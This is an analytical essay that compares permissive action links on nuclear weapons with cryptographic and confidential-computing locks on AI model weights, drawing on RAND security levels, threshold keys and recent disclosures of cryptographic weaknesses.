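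Opinions differ on how well it works. In 1987 Stein and Feaver reported a belief that even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory could not detonate such a weapon without the code. In 1976 an American admiral had claimed only that the locks would "reduce the probability" of an unauthorised detonation. The weapons improved in between, which may explain some of the difference. But Agnew was never convinced, and neither claim came with published test results.

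A weapon that can disable itself is easier to sabotage, because a saboteur may only need to trigger the protective system that a thief would have to defeat. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) treats "denial of authorized use" as a threat alongside unauthorised use. The term covers any unauthorised act that would stop a weapon from working when properly ordered, including one that only makes people believe a critical component is faulty. The department addresses this always/never dilemma through inspections. Its staff must check whether each control harms other aspects of surety, and look for tampering in components, codes and the supply chain.

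### Authentication codes and unlock codes

The Energy Department sheet describes a locked weapon as one whose use is "dependent upon code possession". Such a lock moves much of the security problem from the weapon to the people who keep the code.

The president carries a card, nicknamed the biscuit, with a code that proves who is speaking. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish an authenticating code, which shows that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, from an enabling code, which unlocks a missile or a warhead. Journalists often write that the president carries "the nuclear codes", but the biscuit has only an authenticating code.

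An American launch order uses both authentication codes and unlock codes. The president chooses a war plan, and an officer in the Pentagon's war room issues a challenge that the president answers from the card. The war room then writes a message, reportedly about 150 characters long, containing the plan, the time of attack, an authentication code and the unlock codes. Crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare it with the authentication code. If the two match, they use the unlock codes and carry out the launch procedure.

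Losing the biscuit is therefore less dangerous than it sounds, because a finder would still have to persuade the war room that they were the president. The greater risk is that the real president cannot give an order. Knight-Boyle recounts that after Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI recovered it from a bin. Jimmy Carter is rumoured to have sent his to the dry cleaner in a suit. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months. Knight-Boyle also reports the claim that the National Security Agency generates a new code every day, which is hard to reconcile with the Clinton story. If the president receives a new card each day, somebody should have noticed the loss within a day. Either the cards change less often or the people responsible for replacing them were not doing so.

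The military holds the unlock codes. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, writes that only high-level command centres hold the unlock and authorisation codes for bombers, silo-based missiles and submarines, whose locks date from 1970, 1977 and 1997 respectively. Lewis and Tertrais write that the unlock codes are also on sealed cards in the units. If they are right about missile units, a safe could be the only barrier between a crew and the code. For Minuteman, Blair's account is probably more reliable, because the 1977 history records that the purpose of the change was to remove the code from the control centres.

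Even on Blair's account, the locks restrain crews much more than the command centre's staff. A crew that receives matching codes assumes that the president gave the order, but every code in the message comes from the command centre, so the lock would also open for a message that the staff composed on their own. The United States relies on the presence of several people and the discipline of the officers to prevent this. A company that encrypts its model weights would similarly depend on the staff who run its key server.

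### Splitting, changing and grouping codes

The simplest protection against a disloyal code-holder is split knowledge, in which two people each learn half of a combination and neither can open the lock alone. If either half is lost, nobody can open it. A threshold key, which needs only some of its holders, reduces that risk. Lewis and Tertrais point out that officials also use the phrase "two-man rule" for different arrangements, such as a second official who verifies an order, or separate chains of command for launchers and warheads. Anyone told that a system has a two-person rule should ask which arrangement is meant.

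Codes also need changing, because anyone who has seen one can use it until it is replaced. With thousands of weapons, this was a large clerical task. In 1995 American engineers began developing a code management system to make recoding simpler and faster. It was fully operational in November 2001 and served every PAL by the spring of 2004. One part of it, a cryptographic processor that went into weapons in 1997, had a potential Year 2000 fault, which briefly put the locks at risk of failing.

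With category D locks, commanders could unlock a whole group of weapons with one transmission, which made a wartime order shorter and more likely to get through. But one leaked code would also expose every weapon in the group, so a leak could do more harm if the group was larger. War on the Rocks describes American safeguards as focused on the time before the president authorises nuclear use, and PALs as protection mainly for transport and storage.

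### Too many holders and too few

If only one command centre held the codes, an enemy could disarm the United States by destroying that centre, so the military keeps copies. The Pentagon's war room has an alternate at Strategic Command in Nebraska, and both have airborne backups. One of these aircraft, a converted Boeing 747, carries all the codes needed to issue a launch order, according to Blair. Each copy makes the forces harder to paralyse, but it also adds people who could misuse the codes or let them leak.

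Giving the code to more holders raises the risk of misuse but lowers the risk that an attack destroys every copy. Let *p* be the chance that one holder misuses the code and *q* the chance that an attack destroys one holder. With *n* independent holders, the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ and the chance of losing every copy is *q*ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1 per cent and *q* is 50 per cent. Going from one holder to five raises the chance of misuse from 1 per cent to nearly 5 per cent. It lowers the chance of losing every copy from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent. But real holders are not independent. One strike may destroy several centres, and a bad practice may spread to all of them, as happened with the zeros.

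Presidents also dealt with the danger of a destroyed headquarters by delegating authority in advance. In April 1956 Dwight Eisenhower gave air defence forces permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain senior commanders respond to a major attack if they had no time or means to reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in place, although McGeorge Bundy had warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

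Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response"*, published a declassified record of an October 1968 meeting about the standing orders that delegated authority to commanders, code-named Furtherance. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, commanders were to strike both the Soviet Union and China with full force, whichever had attacked, even if the attack was accidental or conventional. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Lyndon Johnson, "This was dangerous", and the Joint Chiefs agreed. The next day, Johnson changed the orders to allow a limited response against the country that attacked and to require a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack.

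Later governments withdrew delegated authority step by step. Until 1992, the commander of North American air defence still had permission to use low-yield defensive weapons over American and Canadian territory and waters, but only under severe restrictions and after repeatedly trying to reach civilian leaders. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually concluded that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning systems and communications also made delegation easier to give up, because a president who can be reached in minutes has less need to authorise commanders in advance. Whether any delegation survives is uncertain. Knight-Boyle writes that it has ended entirely, while Burr wrote in 2012 that the answer was not on the public record.

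The people able to fire a weapon have to be the same people who are authorized to fire it. Advance permission is useless without the code, and a crew with everything it needs to fire can do so without permission, as missile submarine crews could until they got coded control. A government that wants locks, but also wants its forces to be able to fire after the capital is lost, must put codes within reach of the people it trusts to act alone.

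### Offering locks to other countries

A lock on one country's nuclear weapons also protects other countries, so American officials were sometimes willing to share the technology, even with a rival. In the early 1970s they helped France through what they called negative guidance. French scientists described their work on locks, and the Americans told them when their approach was wrong. This got around legal limits on sharing weapon information. In 1971 the United States offered its lock technology to the Soviet Union, which developed a similar system.

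China asked for help with its locks in the early 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused because it believed that explaining American locks would reveal too much about American warheads. This difficulty grew as locks improved from external padlocks, which reveal little about the weapon, to devices deep inside the warhead, which nobody can fully explain without explaining some of the warhead.

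American lawyers saw a legal obstacle to giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons, Linton Brooks told Agnew, and Pakistani officials feared that an American lock would contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. The United States instead spent about $100 million after 2001 on helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training. Pakistan could accept this help with custody because it put no American device in its warheads. Pakistan then seems to have built its own locks, since Lewis and Tertrais name it with the United States, Russia and France as countries known to have them.

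The Pakistani fear was reasonable even if no American had planned such a switch. A buyer who cannot inspect a lock has to trust its maker, and making a lock more tamper-resistant also makes it harder to inspect. A government that imports AI chips with built-in controls faces the same problem.

### Gaps in the record

Much of the evidence about how these locks perform is still secret. The Department of Energy lists the manual for handling PAL codes among its references and marks it as classified. The Energy and Defense departments have had written procedures for assessing use control since 1981, but the findings are not public. Declassification is slow and erratic. The National Security Archive, a research group that seeks the release of government papers, waited nine years for the record of the 1968 meeting. In another Furtherance document, Burr found that reviewers had blacked out a paragraph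 about presidential control that the government had already released in full in the 1990s.

The public account therefore depends heavily on a few insiders. Blair served in a Minuteman control centre, later wrote a classified study for Congress and co-founded Global Zero, a movement to abolish nuclear weapons. He chose which pages of the manuals to publish. Lewis, Tertrais and Knight-Boyle all cite him repeatedly, so when they agree about the handling of codes, he may be their only source. His evidence on the zeros is good because it includes documents that others can check. Much of what he and other insiders write about who holds the codes today is not supported by such documents.

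The "always" side is easier to test, because crews can rehearse a launch. But the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) finds that the military measures how reliably crews carry out an order separately from how reliably the weapons work, so the overall probability of success is unknown. On the "never" side, there is no public case of a thief having to defeat a modern lock on a stolen weapon. The absence of any unauthorised nuclear explosion may be due to the locks, the guards or a lack of serious attempts.

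The closest case to a test of such locks is Ukraine, which had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up. Russia controlled the locks and the command system, and Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give the weapons up. Ukraine had the weapons, engineers and several years in which to work on the locks, but there is no confirmed public account of how the locks stood up to an attempt to open them.

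## Theory: what encryption can and cannot do for model weights

Few people outside a handful of governments can check how hard it is to get past a modern PAL. Encryption is easier to judge because its methods are public and anyone can calculate how many guesses a key would take. A 128-bit key, a common length, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine testing a billion billion of them every second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. Someone who copies an encrypted file of model weights faces no limit on guesses but would still fail.

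This calculation assumes that the key is random, that the thief cannot find it, and that the cipher has no mathematical shortcut. The key to an encrypted AI model is difficult to keep from thieves because an ordinary machine needs it to run the model. Shortcuts became a more pressing worry in 2026, when AI systems began to find them.

### Storage, transit and use

A developer can encrypt weights in storage, so that anyone who steals a disk or copies the file gets unreadable data. It can also encrypt them in transit, for example when sending them from its own data centre to a cloud company's. The two computers first agree on a fresh key using public-key cryptography, which lets parties with no shared secret create one and check each other's signatures. The sender then encrypts the file with that key. Encryption in storage and in transit is routine and takes little computation.

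Encryption in use means keeping the weights encrypted while a processor calculates with them, which is much harder than encrypting them on disk. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor multiplies numbers derived from the user's prompt by billions of weights. Ordinary hardware has to decrypt the weights to do this. A popular model runs around the clock, so a readable copy is always in the memory of many chips, where disk encryption does not protect it.

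The weights are then only as secure as the machine that decrypts them. An administrator of that machine, an intruder with an administrator's rights or the owner of a rented data centre may be able to read the weights there, however long the key is. Confidential computing is meant to keep these people out. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks that put the slowdown below 7 per cent, but the developer has to trust the hardware. Cryptographers have looked for ways to run a model without relying on a secure place to decrypt it.

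Most research on running models under cryptographic protection has a different aim from locking weights. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run language models and similar networks this way. Some hide the user's prompt from the company that runs the model, some hide the weights from the user, and some do both, which adds the most overhead. A lock on weights has to hide them from whoever operates the machine. The published running times are therefore only a rough guide to how much such a lock would slow a model down, and they probably understate it.

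### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Given the encrypted forms of 2 and 3, it can produce the encrypted form of their sum, 5, or their product, 6, without learning any of these numbers. Only the holder of the key can read the result. A developer could in principle send encrypted weights to a data centre, which would run the model and return encrypted answers. A thief who stole the file could do the same calculation but could not read the result. The developer would have to decrypt every answer, and would need a way to ensure that it was decrypting an answer and not a piece of the model.

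The method is slow partly because it supports few operations. The scheme that Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used in an open-source system can add numbers, multiply them and shift them along a list. A language model also needs exponentials, division and square roots, so designers approximate these with polynomials, which use only addition and multiplication. A more accurate polynomial generally takes more multiplications. Each multiplication uses up part of a fixed allowance, and when the allowance runs out, the system has to refresh the encrypted numbers in a slow step called bootstrapping. As a result, operations that take almost no time in an ordinary model can take up most of the running time of an encrypted one.

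Fan and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on an encrypted prompt using a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. Processing 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, took 366.4 seconds. On the same chip, an earlier encrypted method took 1,651.9 seconds for the same task, and an unencrypted model takes a fraction of a second. The server still held the weights in readable form. Encrypting them too would take more computation, because every multiplication by a weight would involve two encrypted numbers instead of one.

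According to a survey that Das and colleagues cite, homomorphic encryption slows computation by a factor of about ten thousand. Closing that gap would take about six more improvements as large as the one Fan and colleagues achieved. Adding chips does not reliably help. According to *TurboFHE* (2026), one earlier system ran slower on eight graphics cards than on four because the links between the cards could not carry enough data. Data centres have faster links than the workstation in that test, so the problem would be less severe there. The largest model tested in *Cachemir* (2026), which adapts the method to writing text token by token, also had eight billion weights.

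### Splitting a model between computers

Secure multiparty computation splits the numbers among several parties, none of whom can read them alone. For example, two companies might hold a weight of 7 as the shares 19 and −12. Each share looks random, and only the sum reveals the weight. The companies can add numbers by working on their own shares, but they must exchange messages to multiply them, and exponentials and divisions take many rounds of messages. A thief would have to steal both companies' shares to get the model. Either company could also stop the model by refusing to take part, so the arrangement works like a lock that needs both keyholders for every calculation.

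Communication takes up most of the running time. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* collects figures from earlier systems, including about five minutes per token for a model with seven billion weights. At that speed, a 300-token answer, or a couple of paragraphs, would take 25 hours. Another system took about eight minutes per token on ordinary processors. *FuseFSS* (2026) cut the running time for BERT-large, a much smaller and older language model, by about a quarter compared with the best previous system of its kind.

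The protection also fails if the parties pool their shares. Most of the systems Das and colleagues reviewed further assume that everyone follows the agreed procedure and only tries to learn what they can from it. That assumption may be reasonable for two companies with a contract, but not for an intruder who has taken over one of the servers. Protecting against participants who cheat requires considerably more resources.

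The largest model in the 62 systems had 13 billion weights, while the largest commercial models have more than a trillion. For a model with 70 billion weights, Das and colleagues project minutes to hours of computing per token and terabytes of communication for setup. These comparisons are rough, because researchers measure such different things that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems was directly comparable. Even so, homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation both remain impractical for frontier models. If the five-minute figure for a seven-billion-weight model were a hundred times too high, that model would still need three seconds per token, and a frontier model is more than a hundred times larger.

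Das and colleagues report that researchers have recovered weights from models protected by disguises such as shuffling the weights into a secret order. Developers might be tempted to use these disguises because they are less demanding than encryption.

*Maverick* (2026) describes a cryptographic way for a user to check that a remote server has done a model's calculations correctly. For a model with 400 billion weights, a laptop could check the work at 7 to 15 tokens per second, which is fast enough to read along. Such a check could help a customer or an inspector confirm what a server ran, but it does not stop anyone from running the model.

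### Program obfuscation

Program obfuscation is meant to produce programs that anyone can run but nobody can understand or usefully alter. Such a program would be the ideal lock for open weights. A developer could publish a model that answered questions about, say, modifying viruses only when the request carried a digital signature from a licensing body. People who download open weights today can train the refusals out of them, but they could not find and remove the signature check inside an obfuscated model.

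In 2001 the computer scientist Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can scramble every program so that people can still run it but learn nothing except its inputs and outputs. Cryptographers then turned to a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that when two programs of the same size always produce the same outputs from the same inputs, nobody can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this under well-studied assumptions.

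The known methods of obfuscation are far too slow for anything but tiny programs, and no one seems to have published a running time for an obfuscated language model of any size. All 62 systems in the review by Das and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, multiparty computation or both. Obfuscation is therefore further from use than either, although it is the only one of these methods that would let a developer give away a locked model and take no further part in running it.

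### Threshold keys

Until such methods become practical, a developer has to decrypt its weights to run them, and someone has to look after the key. A threshold scheme splits the key among several holders so that a set number of them can use it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a secret among several holders in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The line *y* = 7 + 3*x* crosses the vertical axis at 7, and each holder gets one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line and read off the 7. A single holder has only one point, and lines through that point can cross the axis at any height, so every secret remains possible. A parabola takes three points to determine,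 so using one would require three holders. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. Faster computers do not weaken the method, because the shares held by a group that is one short are consistent with every possible secret.

Choosing how many holders must agree is the always/never dilemma in numerical form. Suppose a key has five holders. At any given time, each has a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable and a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, meaning that a thief controls their share. These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose also that what happens to one holder has no bearing on the others. If three holders must agree, the rightful users are locked out when three or more holders are unreachable at once, and the chance of that is

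10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

A thief succeeds by compromising three or more holders. The same formula, with 1 per cent in place of 5 per cent, gives the thief about a 1 in 100,000 chance. The last column of the table adds a 1 per cent chance that a single event cuts off all five holders at once.

| Holders needed | Lock-out | Wrongful unlocking | Lock-out with a shared 1% risk |
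|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 3 in 10 million | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 2 of 5 | 3 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 5 in 100 million | 3.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 22.6% | 1 in 10 billion | 23.4% |

Requiring any three of five key holders to unlock the weights makes both theft and accidental lockout rare. A thief would have to compromise only one holder if there were a single custodian, while requiring all five would block access whenever one couldn't be reached, so engineers often prefer a majority.

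The shared event, which might be a network failure, a bug in software that all the holders use or a court order against the company that employs them, undoes much of this gain. With three of five holders needed, it raises the chance of lock-out from 0.12 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. More holders would hardly help. With nine holders, of whom five must agree, the chance of lock-out from separate failures falls to about 1 in 30,000, but the total chance is still 1.0 per cent because the shared event cuts off all the holders, however many there are.

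Shared risks weaken protection against thieves even more. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one flaw exposes every holder's share, the chance of wrongful unlocking in the three-of-five scheme rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Five employees who work in one building and log in through one system are closer to one holder than to five. Holders in different organisations and countries, with different equipment, are more independent. But they may disagree about whether to unlock the model, and allied governments may refuse together, which has the same effect on users as if those holders' connections had failed.

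### What no key can do

A threshold key controls only the decryption of the weights. Once enough key holders have agreed and a machine has decrypted the weights, anyone who can read that machine's memory can copy them without permission.

A developer cannot use encryption to recall a readable copy of its weights. Changing the key does not help either, because encrypting the weights again with a new key changes only the developer's own files. A thief who has an old encrypted copy and the old key can still open it, and a thief with a readable copy does not need a key. Changing the code does help with nuclear weapons, because the lock stays on the weapon and the new code makes the old one useless.

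Encryption also cannot distinguish authorised users who mean well from those who mean harm. A biologist who wants to make a vaccine and one who wants to make a weapon may need the same approved model and ask it some of the same questions. Using a key proves only that someone has it, not who they are. A customer may also train an imitation of a model on its answers without access to the weights. To prevent misuse by authorised users, a developer depends on the control it keeps by hosting the model itself.

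### Shortcuts in the mathematics

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that company researchers had found using its model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

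*some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) says outsiders could easily check the HAWK result because the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and anyone can see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result was harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof of such a claim, but experts still have to make sure the theorem is the right one.

A more serious disclosure became public on 2 December. *Joint Statement on Recent Advances in Cryptographic and Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026), from ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three US government bodies responsible for cybersecurity, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", which does not rule out a slower or narrower one. A government might spend a great deal to obtain the weights of a leading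 model, so an attack too expensive to use widely could still be used against them.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so no software update can repair the affected cryptography, and users have to replace it. The companies wrote that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Because the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, outsiders cannot tell from the statement how much an attack would cost or whether a particular lock on model weights depends on the weak mathematics.

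NIST, the US standards agency that issued the post-quantum standards, wrote on 3 December that it had assessed the results reported by Anthropic and "remains confident" in the standards (NIST, 2026). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that this seems to refer to papers on a different subject that Anthropic published on 30 November, not to the undisclosed weaknesses. The explicit assurance that those weaknesses do not affect the standards comes from the two companies that found them. It is probably sound, since the government is urging the adoption of the same standards on its own most sensitive networks.

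Some readers have tried to work out which algorithms are weak from the methods the National Security Agency (NSA) told those networks to look for. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, warns that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so an algorithm it leaves out is not necessarily insecure.

In October 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan for replacing older cryptographic methods. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the main public-key methods now in use, after 2030. By early December, Soghoian reports, NIST was preparing a faster schedule. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027, with an earlier date for critical systems.

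Replacing an encryption method protects only what a developer encrypts or sends afterwards. NSA (2026) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in order to decrypt it later. Someone could record encrypted model weights in transit and wait for a way to recover the key. A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, but it does not lose its ability to help make a biological weapon. Weights with dangerous abilities may therefore need protection long after they stop being worth selling.

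### Keys fixed in a chip

Designs that tie a model to approved chips usually give each chip a secret key at manufacture. The chip signs its attestations with this key, and the developer releases the key that decrypts the weights only after checking the signature. The chip also carries a fixed public key for checking that new firmware, the chip's built-in software, comes from the chip's maker. The secret key and the fixed public key together form the chip's root of trust.

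Someone who broke the mathematics behind the signatures could imitate an approved chip and receive the key to the weights, or pass off altered firmware as the maker's. A developer can re-encrypt a file in an afternoon, but nobody can change a key or algorithm that is permanently part of a chip. The maker could not safely send a correction, because the chip would check it with the broken signature method. The NSA advises buyers to prioritize quantum-resistant roots of trust, because such components may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", and warns that some equipment may need costly replacement.

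Garrett, who develops security software, describes the problem in TPMs, chips that store keys proving a computer's identity. Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only two older public-key algorithms, but he does not conclude that their owners should abandon them. He estimates that physically extracting a key from one costs at most tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking the algorithms mathematically costs more than that, a weak key in a TPM may still be safer than a strong key on a disk. He cannot make the comparison because the cost of breaking the algorithms is not public.

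A government that required locks on AI chips would face the same uncertainty about every chip already sold. The NSA recommends leaving enough memory and processing power in new equipment to change algorithms later. This spare capacity would keep chips usable if an algorithm failed, but anyone who stole the maker's signing key could also use an update to remove the lock.

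## Engineering studies: weights that only approved hardware can decrypt

Running a model on encrypted weights is still far too slow, so engineers have focused on controlling which machines can decrypt them. The developer can keep the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage and the key in a separate key service, which checks a machine's attestation before letting it decrypt the weights in protected memory. If this works, a developer can run its model in someone else's data center without revealing the weights to them.

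*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic, describes such a design in detail. The paper assumes that the model's owner, the customer who sends data to the model, and the provider who runs the machines do not trust one another. It also assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the protected memory, including the machine's operating system.

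### From encrypted file to running model

The developer starts by encrypting the finished weights. It has to trust every person and server that handled them before that, because one forgotten readable backup defeats the lock. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the readable copy, or training the model inside protected memory so that even the developer's staff never have direct access to the weights. Both measures make theft harder, but a developer that keeps no readable copy and then loses the key also loses the model and the money spent training it, which RAND put at nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

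The developer and the provider also need a program to load and run the model. It will hold readable weights and customers' data at the same time, so every party should be able to inspect its source code. But machines run a compiled version of the code, and whoever compiles it could secretly alter it. To detect this, several parties can compile the same code separately and check that the results match exactly. They still have to trust the compiler and any other outside software they all use.

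When a machine starts, its security hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key, and the signed document is called an attestation. Anyone who relies on the attestation has to trust the hardware's maker to measure the software correctly and keep the signing keys secret. A thief with a leaked key could imitate an approved machine.

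The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with a policy listing the programs that may have the key. Anyone who can edit the policy is as powerful as someone who knows the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account at a cloud company, finds the encrypted weights, adds himself to the policy and decrypts them without having to break the encryption.

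Who can edit the policy depends partly on where the key service is:

- **With the cloud company that runs the model.** This is convenient, but that company can technically get at the key.
- **On the developer's own machine.** The cloud company no longer has access, but the developer has to build and guard the service itself, which is difficult.
- **Inside the protected memory.** The key never leaves, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's advice as requiring this for the most dangerous models.

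Some protected environments have no permanent storage, so a key service inside one would have to keep the key in working memory on a machine that is never turned off. A power cut could then lock out the rightful owner, which is another example of the "always" failure.

If the attestation satisfies the policy, the service sends the key, encrypted with a public key that the program has just created and included in the attestation. The matching private key exists only in the protected memory, so the provider's staff can copy the message in transit but cannot decrypt it. This step doesn't require trusting anyone new, though the cryptography has to be sound.

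The program then decrypts the weights and starts answering requests. An AI accelerator, usually a graphics chip (GPU) separate from the main processor, does most of the arithmetic. Accelerators with their own confidential-computing support can receive the weights over an encrypted link. If the accelerator lacks that support, the weights cross the link unencrypted, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight". While the model runs, the developer has to trust that the chip's designers isolated the memory properly and that nobody with physical access to the machine attacks it.

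The developer can refuse the key the next time the machine starts. It has to do this when someone finds a flaw in an old version of the program, because a thief could otherwise run that version to extract the weights. Refusing the key does not stop a machine that already has it in memory. For very risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service disconnected except when a machine needs to load the weights.

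A weapon lock opens for anyone who enters the right code. In this design no person needs to know the key, so there is no code for a crew to keep in a safe or for a command centre to misuse. The weak point is the policy, which an engineer could leave too permissive to avoid delays, much as Strategic Air Command left its dials at zero.

### Security levels

Whether such a lock is good enough depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

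| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption of the weights as far as practical |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Encrypted storage, with keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access only through interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data |
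| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; no way to recover a lost key |

RAND set three conditions for using confidential computing at SL4. The protected environment must resist physical attack, the key must be created inside it and stay there, and the environment must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. The GPU versions of confidential computing available in 2024 did not meet the first condition, and renting a key service from a cloud company does not meet the second.

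The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. They disagreed much more about how to stop the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible".

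At SL5, RAND accepts that a lost key cannot be recovered and puts security ahead of keeping the model available. Designers of nuclear weapons could not make that choice. A company can survive an outage, so it can give more weight to "never" in the always/never dilemma, at least for a model that it does not sell.

### Hardware that does not exist yet

In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI called on the industry to extend confidential computing from ordinary processors to AI accelerators. It wanted every accelerator to have its own cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt weights for particular chips belonging to authorised parties. OpenAI explained that keeping weights offline, as the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet can do with its key, would not work because a model is of little use unless customers can reach it. It conceded that confidential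 computing systems on ordinary processors have "had their share of vulnerabilities" and that accelerators would have some too.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of requirements for the top security level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, on behalf of a non-profit task force. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. They would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Only signed code could run there, and at least two people would have to approve sensitive operations.

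Current accelerators do not meet the draft's requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, protection of the accelerator's memory depends partly on the main processor, so a flaw in the processor could expose weights on the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control its own memory and to guard against a series of individually approved operations that together leak the weights. They warn that such features take years to develop and that developers have to approach chip makers while the chips are still being designed.

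The draft also includes a physical limit on how much data can leave a weight enclave, in case the lock fails. Copying the weights would then take impractically long, even if nobody noticed the attempt. RAND had proposed a similar limit, with a possible cap for SL4 of 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 400 tokens a second at about four bytes per token, which is enough for a few dozen conversations at once. A popular public service produces far more, so this barrier suits a model that a company uses internally.

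Thiergart and colleagues do consider internal use, mainly at a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Even there, a data limit can easily be too loose. RAND's example for SL3 would let each of up to 50 researchers take out one gigabyte a month. Somebody who controlled all 50 accounts could remove a terabyte of weights in 20 months. RAND also advised treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, because a compressed or partial copy may still work well. On that assumption, the theft would take two months.

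*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, argues that companies cannot reach SL5, the top level, by themselves, because a company pays for extra protection while most of the benefit goes to the public, and because only a government can offer counterintelligence support against foreign infiltrators. The argument about incentives is convincing for SL5 but weaker for SL3 and SL4, since a company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has its own reasons to keep criminals and competitors from taking it.

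### Locks in commercial use

Early protected environments had little memory and needed specially written software, which ruled out large models. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that newer processors can protect an entire virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), which can run ordinary programs. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Tencent rent out such machines. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Nvidia started work on the equivalent for GPUs because a single customer asked for it.

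Setting up such a system was still laborious in 2025. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford group's prototype, which connected a laptop to a model on a protected Nvidia H100 in the cloud. The group had to write its own software because no existing code covered the whole connection. In *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (October 2025), Red Hat announced work on an open system that would let businesses use proprietary models on highly sensitive data.

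Companies have since put the technology into products. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone, on servers meant to keep even their operator from reading the data. Google Cloud now hosts part of it, using confidential-computing features from Intel and Nvidia. Apple's users therefore depend on another company's machines, which is the situation attestation was invented for. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, runs its models in protected virtual machines. Its *Confidential Computing Primer* says that an Intel service checks each attestation, so customers don't have to rely on Cohere's own assurance.

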